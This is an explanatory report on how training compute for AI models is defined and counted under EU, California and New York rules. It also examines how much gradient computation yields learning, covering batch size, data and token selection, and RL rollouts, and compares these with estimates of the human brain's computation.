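Providers may count operations or use hardware time, as long as they believe the result is within 30% of the true figure. They must document their assumptions and count operations equally in every number format. For large dense language models, the Commission accepts the 6ND rule. A footnote defines "large" as having significantly more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. This test excludes almost no models. A model with a billion parameters would pass it even with a context of a billion tokens, where attention would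 take far more compute than all the other operations. A sensible test would compare the context length with the model's width.

### The outside experts' definition

Erben and colleagues were among the outside experts who advised the Commission through a pool at its Joint Research Centre, but the Commission did not adopt their definition. The definition in their report starts from parameter updates. An operation counts if it either directly updates the parameters of the final model or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

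Rollouts and self-play of the kind AlphaGo Zero used count under the second question, because the model being trained has to generate them. Ordinary synthetic data doesn't count, even if the developer keeps it private, because another developer could train a different model on it. Discarded branches of research don't count either, so the two definitions agree on experiments.

Erben and colleagues tested their questions on the preference tuning of Tülu 405B. The developers collected prompts, had several models answer them, asked another model to rate the answers, and paired better answers with worse ones. This work doesn't count because its results are reusable. The developers then ran the reference model to find the probability it assigned to each answer. Those probabilities are useful only for training that model, so the forward passes that produced them count, along with the training itself.

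Erben and colleagues leave out reusable data because it resembles any other dataset. Nobody counts the effort of writing the human part of the training text, and an auditor would struggle to find the synthetic part or work out which model wrote it. They also wanted to avoid treating developers that generate data themselves differently from those that buy it. They acknowledge that the Act's recital poses a difficulty for their position because it explicitly names synthetic data generation.

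The two definitions also differ on models made from other models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and combines them as the experts of a larger model. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, plus any further training, because they argue that combining models doesn't add up their abilities. That gives 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the further training. The Commission would count the training of all the weights, which comes to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could hide compute under their rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no sign of this.

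They would also let developers leave minor operations out of their detailed records if these operations together took less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asked about them. This cutoff roughly equals the error that remains after averaging the estimates from the two methods. It is small enough for a threshold meant to distinguish models whose compute differs tenfold, though a model near the threshold could end up on either side of it.

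### Industry guidance and American laws

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published guidance on measuring training compute. Erben and colleagues describe it as a consensus among several leading developers and mostly follow its technical recommendations. But they thought it needed additions to deal with "cumulative" compute, because it didn't fully cover newer ways of training.

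California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law doesn't mention synthetic data or recomputation, so it specifies which stages of training count but not which operations within a stage.

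New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but also required the compute for the final training run to cost more than $100 million at average market prices. At the prices and utilisation rates that Denain and Wu assumed, 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training would cost $120 million to $560 million, so the cost requirement would have excluded few models. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million, so it would have covered some models trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

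### One model under five definitions

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. A developer pre-trains a model that uses all 100 billion of its parameters for every token. The training data contains 10 trillion tokens, of which 1 trillion are synthetic. To produce the synthetic data, the developer generates 10 trillion tokens with a 150-billion-parameter model and discards 90% of them, and it keeps the dataset private.

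In reinforcement learning, the model generates 2.5 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on each token once. A simple program scores the answers, so there is no reward model. There is also no reference model. Every training step uses full activation recomputation. The developer's experiments use another 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three quarters of it for trial training runs without recomputation and one quarter for evaluations and failed attempts to generate data.

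| Work | Calculation | FLOP | FLOP in backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Policy updates | 6 × 10¹¹ × 2.5 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Rollout generation | 2 × 10¹¹ × 2.5 × 10¹² | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | none |
| Synthetic data generation | 2 × 1.5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | none |
| Activation recomputation | 2 × 10¹¹ × 1.25 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | none |
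| Experiments | assumed | 24 × 10²⁴ | 12 × 10²⁴ |

The next table adds these items up under five definitions. Each row includes everything in the row above it.

| What counts | Total FLOP | Backward share |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps only | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 67% |
| Plus rollouts (Erben and colleagues) | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| Plus private synthetic data (European Commission, cumulative compute) | 1.10 × 10²⁵ | 45% |
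| Plus recomputation (everything the chips executed for this model) | 1.35 × 10²⁵ | 37% |
| Plus experiments (all research compute) | 3.75 × 10²⁵ | 45% |

The largest total is five times the smallest. The backward share falls as the definition includes more forward passes, but rises again in the last row because most of the experiments are training runs. The released model's own backward passes account for 13% of all research compute.

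The model is below the EU's threshold under Erben and colleagues' definition and above it under the Commission's. The discarded samples put it over the threshold. Counting only the synthetic text that the developer kept would add 3 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁴, for a total of 8.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. If the developer published all the synthetic data, the Commission's total would fall to 8.0 × 10²⁴, also below the threshold, although the model would be identical.

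The Commission's 30% error margin could also change the result. It would allow a developer to estimate 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the run finished, even though the true total was 1.1 × 10²⁵. California's law would not cover the model under any interpretation, because even the developer's entire research compute is below 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Counting broadly or narrowly

The main argument for counting broadly is that regulators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and models gain abilities from more than parameter updates. Erben and colleagues cite research on school-level maths problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on a standard test. Fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, with only about 2% as much compute as its original training. A 125-million-parameter model reached 63% by similar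 means. Compute counts that include only parameter updates would barely reflect these gains.

The Commission's broader count would come closer, but it would also miss part of the contribution. Synthetic data is useful largely because of what the model that wrote it had already learned. The Commission counts the forward passes that generated the data but excludes the training of parent models in distillation. Erben and colleagues considered adding the training compute of helper models but decided against it, because nobody can say how much of that compute contributes to the new model's ability. If a hundred developers use the same parent model, counting its whole training run a hundred times would be absurd, and there is no obvious way to divide the run among them.

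Broad counting also gives developers fewer ways to avoid a threshold. If only training steps count, a developer near the threshold can train on fewer tokens and use the saved compute to generate and filter better ones. But broad definitions can discourage useful techniques. Merging separately trained models increases total compute much more than it increases capability, so a rule that counts every component could discourage merging even when it would improve the model.

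Narrow counting is easier to do and to check. Anyone who knows N and D can calculate the FLOP in the training steps, and a regulator can check the result against hardware records. A developer that buys a synthetic dataset may have to guess at the FLOP used to generate it, because it may not know how large the model was or how many samples the seller threw away. The same problem arises if the data came from another company's model over the internet, because the chips that generated it belong to someone else.

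This objection is much weaker when developers generate their own data. They know the size of the generating model and can record how many tokens it wrote, including discarded ones, so they can calculate the FLOP with the 2N rule as easily as they calculate pre-training FLOP with 6ND. In the invented example, the broader count would take one extra multiplication. A rule could require this calculation for data that developers generate themselves and use rough estimates for the rest, though developers might then prefer to buy their data.

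Narrow totals are also not always easier to verify. Cloud companies can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model. These records cover all the work the chips did, including experiments and recomputation, and Erben and colleagues note that hardware measurements can't show what particular operations were used for. To work out a narrow total from these records, a regulator has to rely on the developer's account of what each job was for.

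Another check they propose has a similar problem. A regulator could look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute and investigate whether the developer left something out. If the definition excludes compute used to generate synthetic data, a developer could report honestly and still be investigated, because its model learned from text that took a lot of compute to produce.

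Experiments are easier to exclude on principle. Two developers that train the same model on the same data end up with equally capable models, even if one needed a thousand trial runs to find the method and the other read about it. Once the final run's FLOP are known, the trial runs are irrelevant to a rule about a model's capabilities. They do matter when estimating the cost of developing a new frontier model, because they account for most of it.

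## How much of the gradient computation produces learning

None of these definitions distinguishes a backward pass that improves the model from one that doesn't. A step that reduces the loss on one batch may barely improve the model's predictions on other text, or may even make them worse, and the backward pass takes 4N FLOP per token in every case.

Researchers usually measure learning as the fall in loss on text the model has not trained on, or the gain in success rate on a task. Dividing either measure by the FLOP used gives a yield. A high backward share does not imply a high yield, and several methods raise the yield while lowering the backward share.

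### Gradient noise and batch size

The ideal gradient would be an average over all the training data. A batch gives only an estimate of it, with noise that depends on how much the examples differ. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measured this with the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is

tr(Σ) / |G|²,

where G is the ideal gradient and tr(Σ) is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all parameters. If the noise scale is 1,000, the noise in the gradient from a batch of 1,000 examples is about as large as the gradient itself.

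With the best learning rate, one step reduces the loss by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B),

where B is the batch size, B_noise the noise scale and ΔL_max the progress from a step without noise. When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, doubling it nearly doubles the progress. When it is much larger, doubling it adds almost nothing.

Over a whole run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E that the model needs to reach a given level of performance:

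(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

S_min is the number of steps training takes with very large batches, and E_min is the number of examples it takes with very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, which the theory predicts is close to the noise scale. If the batch is k times the critical size, solving the equation gives E = (1 + k)E_min and S = (1 + 1/k)S_min.

| Batch size relative to the critical size | Examples relative to the minimum | Steps relative to the minimum |
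|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Gradient FLOP grow in proportion to the number of examples processed, so a run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum FLOP, and a run at ten times that size uses eleven times the minimum. Developers accept some extra FLOP because larger batches reduce the number of steps, which must run one after another, while many chips can share the work within a step. Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size increases FLOP by 82% and reduces the number of steps by 82%.

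McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, and the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within about a factor of ten. Useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of examples for image classifiers to millions for a program that played the video game Dota 2. The noise scale rose during training, so a batch size that is wasteful early in a run can be efficient later.

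The noise scale has worked less well for recent language models. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while most developers use Adam or a variant of it. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical size directly. They took copies of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, saved at various points in training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss from smaller batches. For both models, the critical size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated the critical size by several orders of magnitude.

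They then trained the smaller model again, doubling the batch size twice during training. It reached a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps. The larger batches mainly save time, because they process the same tokens in fewer steps.

With a tolerance of 0.01, a batch could pass the test and still waste a fifth of the compute. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) quotes a scaling law (a formula that predicts loss from model size and data) in which the data contribute 2,085/D^0.366 to the loss. At roughly OLMo's budget of 600 billion tokens, the law predicts that training on 22% fewer tokens would add 0.01 to the loss. The differences were smaller in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026). With 10.4 billion training tokens, the best loss changed by at most 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens,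 and was within 0.004 at 2 million. By the same law, those differences are worth about 0.6% and 2.4% of the tokens.

Schaipp's own formula has separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps. For a fixed number of tokens D, it gives a best batch size of

0.667 × D^0.566 tokens,

regardless of the size of the model. The 2018 trade-off, by contrast, implies that a batch of one example always learns most per example, which is wrong for models trained with AdamW. Batches can therefore be too small as well as too large, and the minimum E_min is not a reliable baseline for measuring waste.

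For Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens, Schaipp's formula gives a batch of 25 million tokens, and a DeepSeek formula that Schaipp lists for comparison gives 137 million. Reflection used 50 million, which is between the two, so it is hard to say whether Beam's batches were too large or too small. Both formulas come from much smaller runs. Schaipp's fit also implies that a large enough model could predict text perfectly, which Schaipp acknowledges can't be right.

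The critical batch size also depends on how learning is measured. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) describes models trained on records of users' actions. Their critical batch size was about 570 examples for the loss, but a third of that for measures that emphasise the top of a ranked list. According to the trade-off formula, a run with batches of 570 examples uses twice the minimum compute by the first measure and four times by the second.

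### Skipping examples that teach little

Some examples produce almost no learning because the model already handles them well. *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (Jiang, Wong and colleagues, 2019) proposed skipping the backward pass for many of these. Selective-Backprop runs the forward pass on every example, then decides at random whether each one gets a backward pass, with a higher probability the higher its loss is compared with recent losses. In the paper's experiments, the gradient from only the tenth of examples with the highest losses had the same sign as the full-batch gradient in over 80% of its entries.

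In one test on photographs of house numbers, Selective-Backprop removed about 70% of the backward passes and halved the training time. Skipping those passes reduces the average FLOP per example by a similar proportion, from three times that of a forward pass to 1.6 times. The backward pass's share of compute falls from 67% to 38%, while the yield rises. The forward passes limit what skipping can save, so the researchers also tried reusing old losses and running the selection only every third epoch, which cut the remaining training time by 26%.

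Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to single tokens in *Rho-1*. They first trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and tracked its loss on about 320,000 other tokens. The loss fell notably for 26% of those tokens, stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%.

To choose tokens for training, they used a reference model that had learned from a small, high-quality dataset. A token's excess loss is

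current model's loss − reference model's loss.

A high excess loss suggests that the token is learnable but the model hasn't learned it yet. A random string of digits has a low excess loss because its loss is high under both models. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss, and a 7-billion-parameter model on the top 70%. Compared with ordinary training on the same text, average scores on maths tests were 16.5 points higher for the small model and 10.4 points higher for the large one.

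"Rho-1: Not All Tokens Are What You Need" computes the loss on only selected tokens and counts only those as training tokens, which makes the compute saving look larger than it is. The model still reads the full text, so the forward pass takes the same FLOP. The backward pass hardly shrinks either, because selected tokens draw on earlier ones through attention, and gradients must be propagated back through those positions too. Scoring the text with the reference model adds more forward passes. The gain comes from a better gradient for about the same FLOP, and part of it may come from the high-quality data used to train the reference model, which the ordinary run did not use.

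#### Do the savings survive a fair comparison?

In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a small language model, for 6, 12 or 24 hours with Selective-Backprop, with RHO loss (an earlier method that ranks whole examples by excess loss) or with no selection. Every method had the same computing time, including the time for selection. After 24 hours, the loss on new text was 2.10 without selection, 2.18 with Selective-Backprop and 2.16 with RHO loss.

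Selection gave little benefit even when Kaddour and colleagues didn't count the computation it used. The losses after 12 hours were then 2.21, 2.23 and 2.19. They think earlier studies found larger speedups partly because those studies compared a finished run with an ordinary run that was still in progress. The loss usually falls a lot when developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so the unfinished run looks worse than it should.

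Newer methods ask whether an example's gradient points the same way as the gradient on some target text. The estimated benefit of training on example x is

η⟨P∇L_target, ∇ℓ(x)⟩,

where η is the learning rate, P the optimizer's rescaling of each parameter and the angle brackets a sum of products over all parameters. This comes close to a direct measure of how much learning one gradient produces, and it can be negative. But computing it for every candidate takes a forward and a backward pass per candidate, so a method that rejects half of its candidates does a lot of gradient computation that never updates the model.

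*DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) compared two such methods with random sampling on a 124-million-parameter model. Random sampling finished its run in 28.8 GPU-hours with a loss of 3.519 on benchmark questions. In the same time, MATES, which trains a second network to predict an example's benefit, reached a loss of 3.573, and OPUS, which calculates gradients for the candidates, reached 3.625. OPUS would have needed 209 GPU-hours to process as many tokens as the random run.

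Their own method gets the scores with little extra computation, because the backward pass of an ordinary training step already contains the information needed to score the documents in the batch. They fit a linear formula that predicts those scores from a summary of each document, then use it to rank new candidates without running the language model. By their count, this adds 5.6% to the FLOP, although GPU-hours rose by between 13% and 51%. With four candidate tokens for each one used, the model matched random sampling's final benchmark loss with 7.6 times fewer tokens. A model with 720 million parameters needed 4.7 times fewer.

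These savings depend on the target. When Fan and Jaggi used a sample of general web text as the target, selection gave no improvement, and the loss on web text was slightly higher than with random sampling. Targeting benchmark questions improved benchmark scores but worsened the loss on general web text. The method mostly changes what the model learns, so it makes the gradient computation more or less useful depending on whether one wants the model to learn the target material.

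Filtering the data once, before training, also provides much of the benefit. Models with 720 million parameters averaged 49.0% accuracy on eight benchmarks when trained on randomly sampled data, and 52.2% when the random samples came from a collection of educational web pages. The best run that selected documents during training, with high-quality educational pages as its target, reached 53.1%. Filtering beforehand therefore accounts for about three quarters of the improvement and requires no scoring during the run.

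There is little evidence from large models. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, says the developers used OPUS despite its overhead because it could save a lot of compute on the data it suited. OPUS scored candidate training data against held-out benchmark questions, so any bias in those questions also affected which data was chosen. A developer's decision to use a method at this scale is weaker evidence than a comparison with random sampling would be.

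For fine-tuning, *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) compares Rho-1's token selection with training on all tokens and on a random subset. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 16.7% on a maths test after training on all tokens, 14.7% with Rho-1 and 11.3% with random selection. But training on all tokens reduced its average on four general tests from 45.5% to 40.8%, while Rho-1 and random selection kept it at about 45%. Training on the tokens that random selection left out improved the model's maths but worsened its general performance, so whether their gradients were useful depends on the test.

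#### Repeated data

A second pass over the same text takes as many FLOP as the first, but the model may learn less from it. Fan and Jaggi trained a model on a fixed set of 10 billion tokens, each used 3.36 times on average. With random sampling, it did as well as a model trained on an equal amount of text from a much larger pool, so moderate repetition did not measurably hurt performance.

Selection made repetition more harmful because the selector kept choosing the same documents. When it gave heavy weight to scores from early in training, the model began to overfit after about 20 billion tokens. Giving more weight to recent scores fixed this, since a document's score falls once the model has learned it. This means an example's value changes during the run, so a developer can't calculate it once and reuse it.

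### Rollouts without a learning signal

In reinforcement learning, a whole group of rollouts can be useless. If all G answers to a problem get the same score, every advantage in GRPO is zero, and the scores contribute nothing to the gradient. (A penalty for drifting from a reference model can still contribute.) If the model solves the problem with probability p and each attempt is either right or wrong, the chance of this is

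pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

With a success rate of p = 0.1 and G = 8 answers per group, the chance that a group's answers are all right or all wrong is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or 43%, and nearly all of that comes from groups in which every answer is wrong. With p = 0.5, the chance is under 1%. It rises to 43% again when problems are too easy, at p = 0.9, because every answer in a group is often right.

Larger groups help with hard problems. At p = 0.01, 92% of groups of 8 have no signal, compared with 53% of groups of 64 and 0.6% of groups of 512. This may be one reason Cheng and colleagues found that large groups were best for big budgets. But *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of rollouts per problem made no difference to the final result for a 1-billion-parameter model. Training ran until the model stopped improving, so the final result wouldn't show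 a difference in efficiency along the way.

Many developers filter out groups with identical scores before the policy update, as Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) do in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*. Filtering saves the update's 6N FLOP per token but not the 2N for generation, because developers can't tell that a group has no signal until the model has written the answers and a program has scored them. The table shows the effect for groups of 8, with rollouts of equal length and no reference model. A useful token is one from a group with mixed scores.

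| Success rate | Groups with no signal | FLOP per useful token, unfiltered | FLOP per useful token, filtered | Backward share, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 8.1N | 8.0N | 50% |
| 10% | 43% | 14N | 9.5N | 42% |
| 1% | 92% | 104N | 32N | 13% |

Filtering saves about a third of the FLOP at a success rate of 10% and more than two thirds at 1%. It saves a smaller share of the time, since generation is slow.

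Some methods generate more rollouts until the batch has enough groups with mixed scores, which Jiang and colleagues criticise for using too much compute. Their own method adds rollouts where the scores vary. To support it, they prove that when answers are scored as right or wrong, the size of the gradient from a group is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its scores. This limit is highest when half the answers are correct, but the gradient can still be small or unhelpful even when the limit is high.

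Another option is to make hard problems easier, which Setlur and colleagues did by giving the model the beginnings of correct solutions. They found that training only on problems with this help also improved the model's performance on the same problems without it.

Even in a group with mixed scores, some rollouts are more informative than others. In *Speeding up RL with high-leverage samples*, Goel and Li (2026) consider a problem with success rate p. The average gradient from a correct answer is proportional to 1/p, and from a wrong answer to 1/(1 − p). If both kinds of answer have the same amount of noise, as Goel and Li assume, the signal-to-noise ratio at p = 0.1 is nine times as high for a correct answer. Averaging m answers multiplies this ratio by only √m, so it takes 81 wrong answers to match one correct answer. In ten typical attempts, the one correct answer provides 90% of the signal.

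Goel and Li used this to drop the least informative rollouts before the update. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight GPUs and moved one or two of the three training GPUs to generation. Each of these runs scored at least as well as the ordinary runs in the same time. The results support the method, but they come from only a few runs on a single set of maths problems and don't confirm the factor of 81.

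Yoo and colleagues instead do more gradient computation per rollout. Ordinary GRPO discards each rollout after one update, but they store rollouts for up to ten training steps and reuse those with the largest advantages, adding one old rollout for every two new ones. Average scores on five maths benchmarks rose by 0.6 points for their two smaller models and by 1.7 for a 4-billion-parameter model, though the larger model's gain was about the same size as the variation between runs. Without filtering, reuse at this rate raises the compute from 8N to 11N FLOP per generated token and the backward share from 50% to 55%.

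### How much information an episode contains

A more general argument is that reinforcement learning has a low yield even when the scores vary. A right-or-wrong score at the end of an episode (one complete attempt at a task) contains at most one bit of information. At a success rate of p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

which is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.1 and 0.08 at p = 0.01. In pre-training, every token provides information. The amount in bits is the loss divided by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Fan and Jaggi's 720-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.59 on web text, or 3.7 bits per token.

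An episode of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 1 bit, while 10,000 tokens of web text provide about 37,000. Reinforcement learning uses 8N FLOP per token and pre-training uses 6N, so pre-training receives about 50,000 times as much information per FLOP. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly estimates that reinforcement learning receives less than a ten-thousandth as much as pre-training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a related argument, as has Thinking Machines Lab, which used it to explain why very small LoRA matrices are enough for reinforcement learning.

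The comparison counts bits correctly, but bits are a poor measure of learning. Much of the information in web text is about unpredictable details such as names and numbers, and learning these does little for a model's ability to reason, while the single bit in an episode is about what the developer wants to improve. Because the score applies to the model's own attempts, it can also correct mistakes that never appear in the training text. This may be part of why AlphaGo Zero overtook the network trained on human games.

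#### Ord's scaling claim

Ord also compared reinforcement learning compute with inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. He based the comparison on charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. In the o1 charts, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. Both trends were roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and the one for reinforcement learning was about half as steep. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning compute would need to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

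The o3 chart shows a similar slope, from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. However, the exact factor needed for a 60-point gain is very sensitive to these readings. Going from 33% to 66% over a factor of 100 is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so a gain of 60 points takes a factor of about 4,300. The o3 figures imply about 7,400. Ord's 10,000 is a rounded figure based on "twice as many factors of ten".

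Ord thinks scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile as long as it was a small part of training. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord wrote in November 2025 that leading companies were probably close to that point. Beam had passed it by 2026 in GPU time, though perhaps not in FLOP.

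Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that, for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, more inference often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that no amount of extra thinking would have made possible before, and a comparison on a single maths test doesn't measure this.

Epoch AI mainly objects that there is little data. The slopes come from a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on the horizontal axis, and they describe early methods. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost. In one study of smaller runs, a better algorithm improved scores more than twice as steeply as GRPO. If the same were true for large models, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold, because doubling the slope halves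 the number of factors of ten.

Inference is also getting cheaper. In April 2025, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, took 43 million output tokens. In December, it took 5 million and cost roughly a third as much. This weakens Ord's conclusion about the long-term cost of running reasoning models, but doesn't affect how much a model learns from each FLOP of reinforcement learning. The charts are evidence that OpenAI's methods of 2024 and 2025 produced little learning per FLOP, but they don't show how much better newer methods are.

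### Why there is no single useful fraction

These results can't be combined into a meaningful estimate of how much gradient computation is useful. A run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum compute, and Lin and colleagues saw a notable fall in loss for only 26% of tokens, so multiplying one half by 26% would give 13%. But the 26% is the share of test tokens on which the model improved, and it doesn't show which training tokens caused the improvement. A model might also get worse at the 51% it had already learned if it never saw similar text again.

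At the critical batch size, a step makes half of the maximum progress. Removing any half of the batch reduces that to a third of the maximum, so the step loses a third of its progress. The factor of two for batch size therefore doesn't mean that a particular half of the examples is useless either.

The stages of training also depend on each other. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model pre-trained on only 4 billion tokens, and its success rate on school maths problems rose from about 2% to 18%. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pre-training made later reinforcement learning much more effective, while using a model four times as large did not. Gains during reinforcement learning are therefore partly due to gradients from pre-training, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit.

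The same amount of computation also produces less improvement as training continues. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the first pass through the problems produced about 80% of the final improvement. Later passes used the same kind of computation for much smaller gains, but there is no way to get those gains from that method with less computation.

Researchers can measure whether one complete run learns more than another with the same FLOP. This gives a ratio between two methods, which can't be converted into the fraction of gradients that were useful. For example, Muon needs roughly half as much compute as AdamW to learn the same amount because it makes better use of gradients from the same kind of backward pass, and this doesn't mean that half of AdamW's gradients were worthless.

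## The brain: how much computation goes to learning

Brains also learn, and several forecasters have compared the computation in a human upbringing with the compute used to train AI models. To do this, they need to estimate the brain's computation in FLOP/s, even though the brain does no floating-point arithmetic. The most detailed estimate is in Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. An H100 GPU has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so by this estimate one chip can do enough arithmetic to match a brain,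 though it may not have enough memory.

The estimate is of how much computation would be enough. Carlsmith compares the problem to looking at a steel bridge and working out how many bricks it would take to build one that does the same job. That many bricks would be enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

### From spikes to FLOP/s

Carlsmith relies mostly on a method that adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's signalling. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, which communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike reaches other neurons through junctions called synapses and makes each receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. A synapse's strength, or weight, determines the size of this effect and is roughly equivalent to a parameter in an artificial network.

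Most estimates of the number of synapses are between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Carlsmith assumes that neurons spike 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. Spikes take too much energy for neurons to average about 100 per second, the rate used in some older estimates. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of even 1.8 per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

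In the simplest model, each spike through a synapse takes one FLOP, because the computer only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith's high estimate is 100 FLOP, which allows for details such as how a spike's effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Together these figures give a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with 10¹⁵ in the middle on a logarithmic scale.

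The computer also has to calculate when each neuron spikes. A fairly simple model takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which simulates the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith again settles on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The main evidence for a much higher figure is a 2020 study in which researchers needed a seven-layer artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. At that rate, the whole brain would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this limited weight, partly because the researchers thought a smaller network might be enough.

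Up to this point the weights are fixed, so the calculation describes a brain that can't form lasting memories. Learning is a separate term:

total = signalling + learning + other mechanisms.

Carlsmith expects the last term, which covers things like electrical contacts between neurons and signals from non-neuronal cells, to be small. The learning term is among the most uncertain parts of the estimate.

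### The learning budget

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse for learning, the same range as for transmitting the spike. Learning therefore takes from 1% to 99% of the computation at synapses, depending on which values one picks from the two ranges.

Many of the physical changes are slow, which is one reason to expect a low figure. In two weeks, adult mice lose and regrow only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions that hold many synapses. Adult humans seem to grow at most a few hundred new neurons a day. Even if modelling each of these events took a huge calculation, it would add little to the computation needed to model 10¹⁴ spikes per second. But a slow change can depend on fast computation. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, then at DeepMind, pointed out in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* that a synapse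 might have to update temporary markers at every spike, even if those markers take a long time to affect its weight.

Carlsmith also looked at how much computation existing learning methods would require. Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the network's computation by 2 to 30. For gradient descent, Carlsmith gives a factor of two, reasoning that a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass. In artificial networks, the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass, so the factor should be three.

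The experts Carlsmith interviewed disagreed about how much computation to allow for learning. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards, September 20, 2019*, Richards, of McGill University, thought it reasonable to add an order of magnitude for learning to a base of roughly one FLOP per spike, but said the true figure could be higher or lower. He thinks the brain's learning method scales about as well as backpropagation (the standard algorithm for the backward pass), because people learn, from little data, many tasks that evolution could not have prepared them for.

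Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, gave a lower estimate of the computation needed for learning relative to signalling. His best guess, reported in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*, is that learning doubles the total, since backpropagation has roughly that overhead and is known to work in large systems. He also mentioned work on automatic differentiation with an overhead of at most a factor of six, which is close to the constants of the cheap gradient principle. He considered 100 FLOP per spike a reasonable, if rather pessimistic, estimate for signalling.

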